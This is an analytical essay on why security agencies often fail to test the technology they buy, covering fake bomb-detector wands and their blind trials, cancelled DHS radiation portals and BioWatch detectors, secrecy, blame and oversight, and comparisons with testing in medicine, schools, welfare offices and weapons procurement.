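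Sellers and officials explained away the wands' failures instead of treating them as evidence that the devices didn't work. Iraqi police noticed that the ADE 651 often pointed at people wearing perfume, and McCormick replied that some perfumes contain traces of explosive. In October 2009, a car bomb killed one person and injured 20 in southern Thailand after officers had checked the car with a GT200 and declared it safe. A deputy minister said the operator had been nervous, which had raised his temperature and interfered with the device.

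### Three blind tests

In 2002, years before most of the Thai and Mexican purchases, American researchers ran a double-blind test of the MOLE, an earlier wand from Global Technical. They hid about 20 grams of plastic explosive, and neither the operator nor anyone with him knew where it was. Operators found it in 6 of 20 trials, when guessing would have found it in 5, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Double Blind Field Evaluation of the MOLE Programmable Detection System*.

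Thailand's prime minister, Abhisit Vejjajiva, ordered a test of the GT200 bomb detector after Britain banned exports of such devices to Iraq and Afghanistan in January 2010. On 14 February, testers hid explosives in one of four boxes, and operators found the right box 4 times in 20. Guessing would have been right 5 times on average. A device no better than guessing would score 4 or fewer in about four out of ten such tests, while a device that was right half the time would do so in about one in 170.

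The Mexican army refused an offer from a former president of the Mexican Academy of Sciences to supervise a test of the GT200, saying that its contract with the supplier did not allow one. A judge later ordered a test because GT200 readings were part of the evidence in a drugs trial. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís ran it in a disused ballroom in October 2011 and described it in *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector* (2013). They used eight cardboard boxes at least six metres apart, more than 1,600 stimulant pills and four bullets. Two army operators signed a statement that the conditions were suitable.

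The operators first watched where the sample was hidden, and the GT200 found it four times out of four. When they searched without knowing where it was, they found it 3 times in 20, while guessing would have found it 2.5 times on average. They blamed the failures on tiredness, a flight of stairs and an envelope that supposedly smelled of marijuana. But the GT200 had just worked in the same room, with the same boxes and the same sample, so none of those conditions can explain the failures. Across the American, Thai and Mexican tests, operators found the sample 13 times in 60 trials, while guessing would have found it 12.5 times on average.

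The four early successes also help explain why honest officers trusted the wand. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís judged both operators to be fully confident in it. An officer who already suspects a driver will tend to tilt the antenna towards that car, and some of the drivers he suspects will have something to hide. When he finds it, he credits the wand instead of his own suspicion. Thai officers defended the GT200 by saying it had found explosives, weapons or drugs in 173 of 236 incidents, but they had no figure for how often officers would have succeeded without a wand.

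The same mistake may have weakened an early warning in Iraq. Reuters' *IRAQ* reports that the interior ministry's inspector general said he had advised against buying the ADE 651, but his initial investigation had found it could detect some bombs. If the operators in that investigation knew or guessed where the bombs were, the wand would have seemed to work.

### Bribes, and what happened after the tests

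Some buyers probably knew that the wands were useless. The Iraqi inspector general told American auditors that 75 per cent of the contract's value had gone on kickbacks to Iraqi officials. The auditors also reported that the ministry had blocked an inquiry under a law that lets ministers stop judicial investigations of their own staff, according to a lawyer's blog post that quotes their report, View from LL2's *R v McCormick*. An Iraqi court later sentenced Major General Jihad al-Jabiri, one of the device's main defenders, to four years in prison for corruption, according to Corruption Tracker's *The Worldwide Fake Bomb Detector Scam*.

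Bribery is another possible explanation for these purchases, and in Iraq it is probably a better one than security framing. But the two can work together. According to View from LL2, Thai military agencies bought their wands with special funds that had little political oversight. Officials can hide a bribe more easily when they can spend money on a threat without explaining themselves. A former Thai army chief also justified the purchases on security grounds, saying that price did not matter if a device could save lives.

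Test results did little to end the use of the wands. Abhisit stopped new purchases within two days of the Thai test, but the army chief said he would not order his soldiers to give up the devices they had. Bangkok Post's *Government bombs out* reported that security forces kept using them in the south, where troops worried that relying on the readings put them in danger. A bomb squad there had told American diplomats that it never thought the GT200 worked but had orders to use it. In 2021 and 2022 the army paid 7.57 million baht to have all 757 of its GT200s tested, according to The Nation's *NSTDA explains its THB7.57m test fee for bogus GT-200 bomb detectors* (2022). It presumably had every device tested for legal reasons, since a sample would have been enough to show whether they worked.

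A British jury convicted McCormick in April 2013, and Judge Hone gave him the maximum sentence of ten years. Bolton received seven years that August. Hone accepted that nobody could link the ADE 651 to a specific death, because Iraqi checkpoints used other detectors too, but he found that it had in all probability contributed to deaths and injuries. Iraqi police still carried the detectors three years later. After a car bomb killed shoppers in Baghdad on 3 July 2016, Prime Minister Haider al-Abadi ordered their removal, as DW's *Iraqi interior minister quits* reported. Nearly two weeks later, some checkpoints in Baghdad and Basra were still using them, according to The New Arab's *Iraq's bogus bomb detectors finally banned after Baghdad blasts*.

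### The radiation monitors Congress held back

American customs officers use radiation monitors to check trucks and shipping containers for material that terrorists could use in a nuclear or dirty bomb. The monitors can detect radiation but not identify its source, so harmless cargo such as cat litter and granite sets them off. In 2005 the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, part of DHS, began developing a replacement called the advanced spectroscopic portal, which would also identify the source. The office expected the programme to cost $2 billion to $3 billion.

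Unlike the wands, these machines were based on real physics, but it was unclear whether they were enough of an improvement over existing monitors to justify costing six times as much. In March 2006, GAO asked the office to compare costs and benefits. The office produced an analysis in June and awarded contracts in July. In October, GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2006) reported that the analysis had left out the office's own side-by-side tests of the new and old machines.

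From fiscal year 2008, Congress barred the office from paying for full-scale production until the Secretary of Homeland Security certified that the portals brought a "significant increase in operational effectiveness". The department's 2008 definition required, among other things, that a new portal detect nuclear material at least as well as the old monitors and send at least 80 per cent fewer harmless trucks for a second inspection.

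Customs officers tried the portals three times at working ports and border crossings, as GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013) describes:

- **Early 2009.** The portals sent more trucks for second inspection than the old monitors did, and officers stopped the test after about two weeks. Engineers raised the alarm thresholds in the software.
- **Summer 2009.** The portals sent 70 per cent fewer trucks, short of the required 80. Most of the alarms wrongly indicated material for a nuclear weapon. One portal also shut down without warning, and officers caught the failure only because the old monitors were running alongside.
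- **Autumn 2010.** The office had by now cut the plan to second inspections only, at about $350 million. The portals failed 6 of 10 criteria. They sometimes would not start in the morning, and false alarms held up traffic so badly that officers had to suspend testing.

The secretary cancelled the programme in October 2011. Because Congress had withheld the money for full production, the department avoided most of the planned cost. The evaluation had flaws. Officials justified the decision partly by saying that trucks could not be held to two miles an hour, but they could not show GAO any data to support this. The office's acting director later testified that trucks are held to that speed at state weigh stations.

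### BioWatch

The government set up BioWatch in 2003, after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. Detectors in more than 30 cities collect particles from the air on filters, which staff take to laboratories for analysis. In 2008 DHS began work on a third generation, Gen-3, which would analyse the air automatically and so could give an earlier warning.

The department approved the purchase in October 2009 without fully following its own rules, according to GAO. Those rules call for an analysis of alternatives, which compares a proposed system with other ways of meeting the same need. The analysis for Gen-3 did not fully explore costs or consider benefits and risks. Federal News Network reported that officials had already agreed among themselves on what they wanted.

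In September 2012, GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2012) urged the department to reconsider whether it needed Gen-3 before continuing. The department had already spent $104 million and estimated that the system would cost another $5.7 billion through 2028. The department agreed to reassess the need and the alternatives but refused to delay the purchase while it did so. Alexander Garza, the assistant secretary in charge, told a House hearing that such analysis takes time and that he did not want to hold up the technology, according to Nextgov's *DHS defends acquisition plan for bioweapon detectors* (2012).

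The BioWatch office commissioned the new analysis from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, according to what the institute's analyst Deena Disraelly (2014) told Congress. The institute delivered it in December 2013, and the department cancelled Gen-3 on 29 April 2014. The department evidently did not think the analysis justified spending the other $5.7 billion.

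The older system stayed in place, although nobody had established what it could do. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) advised the department not to upgrade it until its capabilities were known. The review had therefore stopped an expensive replacement, while the detectors already in use did not have to pass a similar review, even though less was known about them.

### Who could stop the money

| Purchase | Test required before full purchase? | Who did the decisive evaluation? | Could users notice failure? |
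|---|---|---|---|
| Wands in Iraq | No | Nobody before purchase | Rarely, and operators took the blame |
| Wands in Thailand and Mexico | No | Government scientists in Thailand and court-appointed physicists in Mexico, both after purchase | Rarely, and operators took the blame |
| Radiation portals | Yes, by act of Congress | Customs officers, who would have had to use them | Yes, from queues and machines that would not start |
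| BioWatch Gen-3 | The department's rules required a comparison of alternatives, and it did a poor one | An outside institute, paid by the programme office | Hardly, because real attacks are so rare |

Independent testing was not enough by itself. Thai scientists independent of the army got a clear result, but the army kept the devices. The TSA's puffer portals had done badly in tests before officials bought them. The radiation portals were different because Congress had made funding depend on the test results and the people running the field tests would have had to deal with the resulting traffic jams.

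Blind testing mattered most for the wands because the operator produced the signal. If he knew where the sample was, as in an ordinary demonstration, the wands would have looked excellent. British army engineers had demonstrated the GT200 at arms fairs between 2001 and 2004, which must have reassured buyers. A radiation alarm doesn't depend on the operator's hand movements, so customs officers could learn what they needed by running the new and old machines side by side.

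These purchases are well known because they went wrong, so they can't show how often security agencies buy useless equipment or how often a test wrongly rejects a good device. Devices that were tested and quietly turned down leave little trace. These cases also can't show that Congress's rule would have protected Iraq, where officials who were taking bribes could have rigged a test. American institutions did not always protect buyers either. In the 1990s a South Carolina company sold about 1,000 similar wands to police departments and schools across the United States before the FBI obtained an injunction.

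Some buyers of fake detectors faced no threat to national security. In 2005 the UN's environment programme and an African wildlife task force bought 15 GT200s, at $5,000 each, to find smuggled ivory. A security threat also doesn't make testing impossible. The UN peacekeeping force in Lebanon bought five ADE 651s to look for explosives in vehicles, and ATSC offered it 80 more. The force tested its detectors for two days and concluded that they were not fit for purpose.

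## How could security framing weaken evaluation?

An African wildlife task force bought the same useless wand as the Thai army, so buyers can skip testing even when national security is not at stake. Security framing might still make missing or weak tests more likely, and critics and researchers have suggested seven ways it could. Several may operate in one case, so a single scandal rarely shows which mattered. But they lead to different expectations about where and when testing fails, which can be checked against the record.

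### Secrecy leaves few people able to check

When an agency classifies data on a tool's performance, rivals and journalists cannot examine it. Most people with the clearance to do so work for the agency or its suppliers.

A security clearance only makes a person eligible to see secrets, and agencies share each secret only with those they think need it. Hathaway (2021), a legal scholar who thinks that excessive secrecy leads to bad decisions, reported that 4.2 million Americans held clearances in 2019, nearly 1.4 million of them at the Top Secret level. But only 13 people could read the finding about shoes and body scanners. Cayford and colleagues note that the technology experts who spoke at a public forum of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had no access to classified material, so they could not advise on the systems the Board was reviewing.

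Insiders who object publicly also risk prosecution. Thomas Drake, a former senior NSA official, told a Baltimore Sun reporter about what he called "fraud, waste and abuse". Prosecutors charged him with illegally possessing a classified email, though Drake insists that he gave the reporter nothing classified. An expert witness for his defence, who was therefore not neutral, argued in *When secrecy gets out of hand* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) that the email should never have been classified. Prosecutors eventually dropped the serious charges, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The number of colleagues who stayed silent after seeing this is unknown.

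Secrecy seems to explain why outsiders discover failures late better than it explains why agencies don't run the tests themselves. If secrecy is what holds evaluation back, evaluation should improve once a secret is out. The Board did review the phone records programme case by case after Snowden's leaks, but Cayford and colleagues compared oversight documents from before and after the leaks and found no significant difference in how the overseers dealt with effectiveness. The TSA also ran its behaviour detection programme in public view without first validating the method.

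### Secret information gets extra credit

Secrecy may also affect the judgement of people with access to secret information. American intelligence agencies strongly prefer classified to open sources, sometimes at the expense of accuracy, according to National Intelligence University (2023), which trains their staff. Just Security's *Does Pervasive Secrecy Impede Intelligence Collection?* adds that the agencies have little interest in assessing how secrecy affects their own work.

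Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, tested whether people treat secrecy as a sign of quality. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for answering hard questions, such as whether information is good. The magazine article *how secrecy can distort data* (2013) gives the design and results of the first two of their three experiments.

In the first experiment, 97 Americans recruited online played the role of a State Department adviser. They read one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each of four foreign politicians, then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the United States should support him. The researchers told some participants that the unfavourable facts were classified and the favourable ones public, and told the others the reverse. Average support was 2.53 among participants told that the unfavourable facts were classified, and 3.01 among those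 told that the favourable facts were classified.

In the second experiment, 56 students read two real policy papers from the 1990s about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru, one by the State Department and one by the National Security Council, which advises the president. Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted* quotes the researchers as saying that the papers argued opposite sides. Each student saw a "declassified" stamp on only one of them. Students who thought the Council's paper had once been secret rated its quality at 8 out of 11 on average, compared with 6.89 among those who thought it had always been public. In the third experiment, people again rated a Council document more highly when they believed it was secret, and they thought better of decisions based on it.

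These effects are modest. The first is about an eighth of the available range. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports average ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information, a gap of half a point on an 11-point scale. The samples were small, all three experiments came from one team, and the participants in the first two were students and members of the public. Professionals who read secret reports every day may be less influenced by a secret label, or may have come to rely on it more.

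The rule of thumb can also be reasonable. Travers and colleagues give several reasons why people might adopt it, including that secret information is sometimes better, as when an investor knows something the market does not. But the rule can mislead readers when they apply it to a weak document.

None of the experiments involved a device or a surveillance programme. It is plausible that a budget committee would go easier on a scanner if it read the test results in a sealed room, but this is a guess. Researchers could test it cheaply by giving two groups of officials the same weak test report, stamping only one group's copies as classified, and counting each group's objections.

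### Urgency puts fielding before testing

Officials who fear an attack next month will not want to spend a year on a trial. The TSA cited this urgency as its reason for installing puffer portals, and the Homeland Security official in charge of BioWatch gave a similar reason for not pausing the new detectors. Buying a machine also shows the public that officials are responding, while running a trial can look like hesitation. Zeckhauser and Sunstein call overreaction to unlikely dangers "action bias", and expect it most when the people responsible can get credit for responding.

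The official's case is strong if the device works, since every month of delay leaves people exposed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector costs $100 million a year for ten years and has a 50 per cent chance of working, in which case it prevents $400 million of expected losses a year. An agency that buys at once and never tests can expect a net gain of $1 billion over the decade. If it waits a year for a trial and buys only if the device passes, it can expect $1.35 billion, because it never pays for a device that doesn't work. The best of the three policies is to buy at once, test during the first year and scrap the device if it fails, which has an expected net gain of $1.45 billion.

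So urgency can justify deploying a device before testing it, but it doesn't justify skipping the test. The third policy also works only if the agency scraps what fails and keeps some sites without the device for comparison.

Urgency may explain why tests are delayed, but it doesn't explain why some are never done. If urgency were the main cause, most untested purchases would come soon after attacks, and tests would follow once the alarm had passed. The record fits this poorly. Seventeen months passed between the bombing of the two Russian airliners and the first puffer portal, long enough for a trial in a few terminals. The TSA began posting behaviour-detection officers about five years after September 2001, and a decade later it still had no valid evidence for most of the signs they looked for.

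### Officials are blamed for attacks and seldom for waste

An official deciding whether to drop a doubtful security measure has more to fear from dropping it than from keeping it. If she keeps a useless measure, the cost is spread over millions of taxpayers and few will notice. But she will be publicly blamed if she drops it and an attack follows, even if the measure would have made no difference. A rigorous evaluation is risky for her because it may force her to decide whether to keep the measure.

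The best evidence that security framing could weaken evaluation comes from experiments on how the public assigns blame. In *A policy maker's dilemma*, McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) asked people about priorities for anti-terrorism budgets before an attack and about blame after one. Both depended on how severe and upsetting the attack was, and hardly at all on how likely it had been. Drawing attention to the likelihood changed people's budget priorities, but not how much they blamed officials after an attack. According to McGraw and colleagues, officials therefore face a dilemma between spending according to risk and guarding against the attacks for which the public would blame them most.

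The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already named part of this pattern "probability neglect". When a danger stirs strong emotions, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and lose sight of how likely it is. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) cites experiments as evidence. In one such experiment, people would pay no more to remove a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water when the risk was ten times larger. In another, people wanted the same payment for accepting a painful but harmless electric shock whether the chance of receiving it was 1 per cent or 100 per cent.

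An effective security device lowers the probability of harm. Someone who ignores the chance of a bombing will probably also not ask whether a scanner halves that chance or cuts it by 1%, which is what an evaluator tries to measure. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, argued that the law often responds to fears formed without regard to probability, and that people worry far more about terrorism than about everyday risks that are statistically larger.

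A defender of security spending can reply that fear is itself a harm. If visible guards lead people to fly instead of drive, the guards do some good even if they never stop anyone. Sunstein partly agrees, and thinks governments should reduce even unjustified fear when the benefits exceed the costs. This argument supports measuring reassurance too, but agencies defending their programmes seldom offer such measurements.

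The experiments also show only what blame an official could expect, not that officials act on it. Some plainly don't, as when Noem ended the shoes-off rule for most passengers, although a shoe bomb on an airliner is the kind of attack for which the public would blame her. Blame can also push officials towards scrutiny. The TSA's acting head lost the post on the day the covert test results leaked.

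If fear of blame influences officials, they should find it easier to cancel a planned measure than to withdraw an existing one, because after an attack they are less likely to be blamed for never introducing a measure than for removing it. The failed devices fit this pattern well. The Department of Homeland Security cancelled its new radiation portals and the next generation of BioWatch before full deployment, but kept the old BioWatch detectors. Other explanations also fit, including that organisations are often reluctant to close programmes that employ people.

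### Auditors check what they can see

An auditor can read a surveillance warrant and decide within days whether the officers followed the law, but finding out whether the warrant made anyone safer may take years and produce no clear answer. In *Effectiveness fettered by bureaucracy*, a later article that draws on the political scientist James Q. Wilson, Cayford and Pieters give this difference as the main reason intelligence overseers rarely evaluate effectiveness. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether outsiders can observe what the staff do and whether they can observe the results. Where outsiders can't observe the results, managers and overseers watch whether staff follow procedures. Intelligence work is an extreme case, so overseers concentrate on budgets and legal compliance.

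The documents that Cayford and colleagues analysed include two examples. The British commissioner for interception, whose job was to check compliance with the law, wrote that he had been "impressed" by how interception had contributed to "striking successes", including the prevention of murders. The successes may have been real, but he did not investigate how many would have happened without interception. The US Senate's intelligence committee pressed for numbers, but it told the agencies to produce the measures of effectiveness themselves.

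A lack of engineers doesn't fully explain why some overseers don't assess effectiveness. The British interception commissioner's office had technical experts on its inspection team and still did not do so. An overseer's mandate also seems to matter. GAO, whose job includes asking whether federal programmes achieve anything, kept asking the TSA that question for years.

This explanation has little to do with security, since it would apply equally to diplomacy or any civilian service whose results are hard to observe. If it is the main cause, such services would be evaluated as poorly as intelligence agencies are, and relabelling a programme would not affect how it is evaluated. Within security, effectiveness checks would exist only where a tester can stage the threat, and the gaps in the TSA's data fit that expectation well. Of the seven explanations, this one seems to account for the most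 cases, particularly in surveillance.

### Some performance laws leave out security bodies

The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 was the first law to require most federal agencies to set goals, measure their performance and report the results to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA)*. An agency's strategic plan must also describe the programme evaluations it used to set or review its goals, as GAO's *agency strategic plan* explains.

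The CIA has no such duty because the law's definition of "agency" excludes it, as the U.S. Code's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees* shows. According to Clinton-era instructions from OMB, the White House budget office, the CIA therefore need not produce strategic plans, annual performance plans or performance reports under this statute.

The law does seem to exempt a security body, but the exemption is narrow. The same clause excludes GAO, the Postal Service and the commission that regulates the post, and the old instructions also let the budget office excuse small independent agencies. The law did not allow an exemption for any military department. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department and the TSA to the Department of Homeland Security, and both departments have to plan and report like other agencies. Most of the American failures described so far therefore happened in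 organisations that the law covered.

The duty is also light, since an agency can meet it by publishing targets and counts, such as the number of bags it searched. The CIA can evaluate a programme without publishing anything, but it still has to answer to the congressional intelligence committees.

If exemptions matter much, exempt bodies should evaluate less than comparable bodies that the law covers. The natural test would be to compare the CIA with the NSA, but nobody outside government can do this because both agencies keep most of their internal assessments secret. Public evidence suggests that exemption from the performance law is a minor cause of weak evaluation. Newer AI laws have broader exemptions, which a later section examines.

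### Buyers cannot judge quality

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what happens in a market where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. He used the example of used cars, but his argument also fits bomb detectors well. Suppose half the makers sell a good device that costs $20,000 to build, and half sell a dummy that costs $50. A buyer would pay $30,000 for a good one and nothing for a dummy. If he can't tell them apart, he will pay at most the average, $15,000. At that price the honest makers lose money on every sale and leave the market, and the dummies remain. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, applied the argument to computer security in 2001. Customers can't see whether a program is secure, so they won't pay more for one that is, and software makers have little reason to take care.

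Security framing could make such a market worse. Real attacks are so rare that a buyer may never find out that a device doesn't work, and secrecy prevents one customer from warning another. Sellers can also use contracts to block testing. The Mexican army cited such a contract when it refused a test of its GT200s.

In Akerlof's model, however, buyers stop paying once they realise that only fake devices are left, and the market collapses. Armies went on paying up to $36,000 for a wand, which the simple model can't explain. Bribes and the operators' sincere confidence in the device explain some of it. Unlike a used-car buyer, governments also employ scientists who can run a blind trial, so their ignorance was partly a choice.

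Expertise doesn't guarantee a good purchase either. The NSA knew surveillance software well, so a lack of information can't explain why it chose Trailblazer over ThinThread, the cheaper rival named in the hotline complaint.

If this cause is at work, useless products should sell best to customers without their own laboratories and stop selling once an independent tester publishes results. The wands fit only the first prediction. They sold to small police departments and poorly equipped forces, but the maker of the MOLE went on to sell the GT200 around the world after the American test of 2002.

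### When a security label brings more scrutiny

Security framing can also strengthen evaluation. Powers to read messages or search phones alarm people in a way that a new payroll system does not, and courts, inquiries and parliaments respond. The United States reformed its intelligence oversight after the scandals of 1975, and many other countries had similar exposures, reports and reforms in the 1990s. A 2017 Dutch law let the intelligence services collect all the data traffic in an area and hack the phones of a suspect's possible acquaintances. As Cayford and colleagues describe, it also set up a committee of two judges and a technical expert who must approve each use of the new powers in advance.

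Few civilian technologies get this kind of attention. Judges reviewed phone-record collection dozens of times, and the Oversight Board then reviewed it too. Probably no hospital records system of the same period was reviewed as much. The American surveillance court and the British commissioners also reported breaches of the rules often enough to show that their oversight was not a formality.

It is less clear whether the security label caused this scrutiny, because the powers that attract most of it also intrude on citizens' privacy. A tax office that collected every citizen's phone records would probably face lawsuits too. If intrusion is the cause, we would expect reviewers to concentrate on programmes that affect their own voters. The American board did examine the collection of Americans' phone records, while no overseer has published a comparable review of the NSA's search for couriers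 in Pakistan.

Public opinion does not reliably support scrutiny. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* reports a survey experiment in which respondents generally disliked secret government negotiations, but minded them less if the talks involved sensitive information and more if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. Nyhan writes in *New Monkey Cage* that withholding part of a document often backfires. For example, the US government encouraged claims of a cover-up by keeping 28 pages of a congressional report on the September 2001 attacks secret for years, allegedly to protect its relations with Saudi Arabia.

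Other experiments suggest more tolerance of secrecy. In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick ran three experiments on covert action and found that people only weakly preferred openness and cared more about whether an operation succeeded. In two survey experiments for *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024), remarks by unnamed officials led people to infer that a policy was working and made them more willing to support the use of force. An agency that hints at secret successes may therefore face less public pressure for proof than one that blacks out a page.

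Scrutiny of security powers is mostly about whether they are lawful and how far they intrude on privacy. Even well-equipped overseers often do not assess whether the powers work. FRA's *Surveillance by intelligence services* records that the CTIVD, which reviews the Dutch intelligence services, set up a network of scientists in December 2014 to advise it, and that it also spent more on technology for its own inspections. Yet Cayford and colleagues found a statement on the committee's website that it does not assess whether the services' methods are effective.

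## Are civilian programmes and weapons tested more rigorously?

Security agencies may seldom measure whether their tools work, but that counts against security framing only if other public buyers do better. Drug regulators and researchers who study ordinary crime do better, but many schools and welfare offices don't. Some weapons are also among the most heavily tested things that governments buy.

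### Seven studies

The best-known count of counter-terrorism evaluations comes from the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that publishes systematic reviews. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question by a set method. For *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) searched databases, websites and book catalogues and found more than 20,000 publications on terrorism. Only 354 seemed like they might discuss an evaluation. Closer reading left 80, of which 21 at least tried to connect a programme with a result.

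Lum and colleagues then kept only studies that compared cases with and without the measure, tracked attacks before and after it, or controlled statistically for other causes. Only ten studies met this standard, which is much less strict than a randomised trial. Three of the ten were medical, including a test of a nerve-agent treatment on monkeys. Lum and colleagues set the medical studies aside because a search for terrorism would have missed most of the relevant medical research.

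Seven out of 20,000 sounds worse than it is, because most of the publications were not about a programme that anyone could evaluate. Of the peer-reviewed articles whose abstracts Lum and colleagues read, 96 per cent were opinion or theory. They also searched mainly in English and had no access to classified evaluations. The fraction therefore describes what academics write about terrorism and can't be used to estimate the share of security programmes that had been evaluated.

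All seven studies used data that ended by 2000, so none evaluated anything bought after September 2001. US spending on homeland security outside the Defense Department rose from $9 billion in 2000 to $32 billion in 2005.

Lum and colleagues pooled several studies of airport metal detectors, and their estimate of the resulting rise in other kinds of terrorism is the one quoted earlier from CrimeSolutions. They also found about 6.3 fewer hijackings per period, so the two effects cancelled out. The detectors may still have been useful, because the sum counts the hijacking of a full airliner and a small bombing as one event each. The studies also measured time in different units, and Lum and colleagues described the pooling as illustrative. They found no clear benefit from fortifying embassies, and more attacks in the short run after military retaliation such as the American raid on Libya in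 1986.

### Later reviews

The count has risen since then, mostly in policing. *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism* (Sydes, Hine and colleagues, 2023) found 70 eligible studies, 16 of them randomised trials, among 63,763 records published from 2002 to 2021. The review covered only police, courts and prisons, not airports or intelligence agencies, so its count isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. Only 20 of the studies measured anything about terrorism itself, and 14 of those counted attacks. Many of the rest measured outcomes such as whether officers could detect lies or whether agencies shared information.

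Reviews that ask narrower questions also find almost no studies that qualify. *Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme* (Neyroud, Aziz and Kubicek, 2024) reports that one review of police programmes meant to build ties with communities found 2,273 candidate studies and kept one. *Non‐Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation Amongst Children* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2025) also found only one qualifying study of effectiveness, and judged it to be at serious risk of bias. Reviews closer to security technology are on the way. *Campbell title registrations to date* (2024) lists one on deterrence and another on protecting crowded places, both registered in August 2024.

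Security departments have had some part in this work. The interior ministries of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly chose the topics for many of the recent reviews. Neyroud and colleagues, two of whom work for such ministries, give the rarity of attacks as one reason the evidence is so thin.

The Campbell Collaboration's 2019 review of closed-circuit television for preventing ordinary crime drew on about 80 evaluations. Police forces and city councils buy the same cameras to protect against terrorism, but there is almost nothing comparable on whether they prevent attacks. The equipment and the buyers are much the same, which suggests that the gap exists because crimes such as car theft are common enough to measure and terrorist attacks are not.

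### Medicine, schools and welfare offices

Medicine has the strictest rule. Since 1962, American law has required drug makers to show in controlled trials that a drug works before they sell it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviewed the drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products, or roughly three in ten, ineffective. This is a rare measurement of how many products don't work when nobody has to prove effectiveness. Doctors had prescribed them for decades and presumably believed in them, much as the Mexican soldiers believed in their wands. Even medicine has gaps, since American companies can sell many medical devices without a new trial if they closely resemble one already on the market.

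Medical regulators still asked for trials in 2020, when Covid-19 was killing thousands of people a day. Pfizer and BioNTech gave their vaccine to half of about 44,000 volunteers and a placebo to the rest. Within four months 170 volunteers had caught the disease, 162 of them in the placebo group, and the FDA authorised the vaccine in December. The trial was quick because infection was common. If terrorists attacked airliners once every five years, as in the earlier example, a trial of a scanner would take 850 years to record 170 attacks.

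Schools, by contrast, buy a lot of untested software. UNESCO's 2023 report on technology in education cited a survey of teachers and administrators in 17 American states, of whom only 11 per cent had asked for peer-reviewed evidence before adopting a product. In Britain, 7 per cent of education technology companies had run a randomised trial. Evidence would be easy to collect, since pupils sit tests every year, and it would be of no use to an enemy.

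Welfare offices have tested some technology even less rigorously. From 2013, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to search unemployment claims for fraud, and for a time it issued fraud accusations without any human check. A state review of 22,427 of these automated decisions found that 93 per cent were wrong. Officials could have discovered this beforehand by running the software on a few hundred old claims whose outcomes they knew.

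Police forces also buy prediction software without checking that it works. In 2023 journalists at The Markup compared 23,631 forecasts that a company had made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes people later reported, and fewer than 100 matched. Burglaries and robberies are common enough to test forecasts against, so a police force that skips this check has much less excuse than the designers of Quiet Skies had.

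### What federal managers report

The Michigan cases don't show how often civilian agencies evaluate their programmes. The best cross-agency figures come from a GAO survey of managers in 24 federal agencies, run from November 2016 to March 2017. Forty per cent said they were involved in a programme, operation or project that had been evaluated within the past five years. Another 39 per cent didn't know, and 18 per cent said there had been no evaluation. The 2013 results were similar. Most federal managers, whatever their department did, could not point to a recent evaluation of their own work.

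The same survey, GAO's *2017 Survey of Organizational Performance and Management Issues*, can be used to compare the Defense Department with the government as a whole, though not on evaluations specifically. The first row below shows the share of managers who answered yes, and the other rows show the share who agreed to a "great" or "very great" extent.

| Statement | Defense | Government-wide |
|---|---|---|
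| My programme has performance measures | 85% | 87% |
| Our measures would show an outsider whether we achieve our results | 47% | 46% |
| I use performance information to allocate resources | 55% | 48% |
| My agency's performance information is easily accessible to the public, as appropriate | 8.5% | 17% |

Only the last row shows much of a gap in the direction critics would expect. The size of that gap is uncertain because it rests on 132 defence managers, about 11 of whom gave one of the two top answers. The other differences are within the margin of error. The figures also reflect managers' opinions of their own measures, and a manager who counts bags searched may sincerely think that this would convince an outsider.

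The evidence for homeland security is thinner. In 2017 GAO scored managers' use of performance data from one to five, and the government-wide average was 3.39. Federal Times' *Government makes little progress in data-driven management* (2018) lists the National Science Foundation, the General Services Administration, the Agency for International Development and NASA as significantly above average, and contrasts them with Homeland Security and Transportation. Transportation is mostly civilian, so a security explanation fits this contrast poorly.

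The 2017 figures are also old. In a 2020 survey, GAO found that 95 per cent of managers had at least one type of evidence for their programmes, but the survey counted any kind of data or research, so this figure can't be compared with the 40 per cent. According to *Can Government Learn*, a column by the advocacy group Taxpayers for Common Sense, a newer GAO report found that managers were using performance information more than they used to.

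### The office that tests weapons

Weapons are the clearest case of technology bought in the name of security, and US law requires independent testing of them. Before 1983 each armed service evaluated its own weapons, and reformers in Congress argued that officers were evaluating weapons on which their colleagues' careers depended. Congress created an operational test office over the Pentagon's objections. Its civilian director, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, reports to both the defence secretary and Congress.

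The director must approve the test plan before a military service can begin operational testing of a major weapon, and the manufacturer's employees generally may not take part in the test. The Pentagon cannot move beyond low-rate initial production until the test is complete and Congress has the director's report on whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

The defence secretary can still order full production of a weapon after an unfavourable report, though. The limit on early production is also loose. Testing of the F-35 fighter ran years late, and Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 900 of the jets by the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. The director's main power is therefore to report bad results to Congress. In 1985 defence secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun on which the Army had spent about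 $1.8 billion, partly because tests showed that it added little to existing defences.

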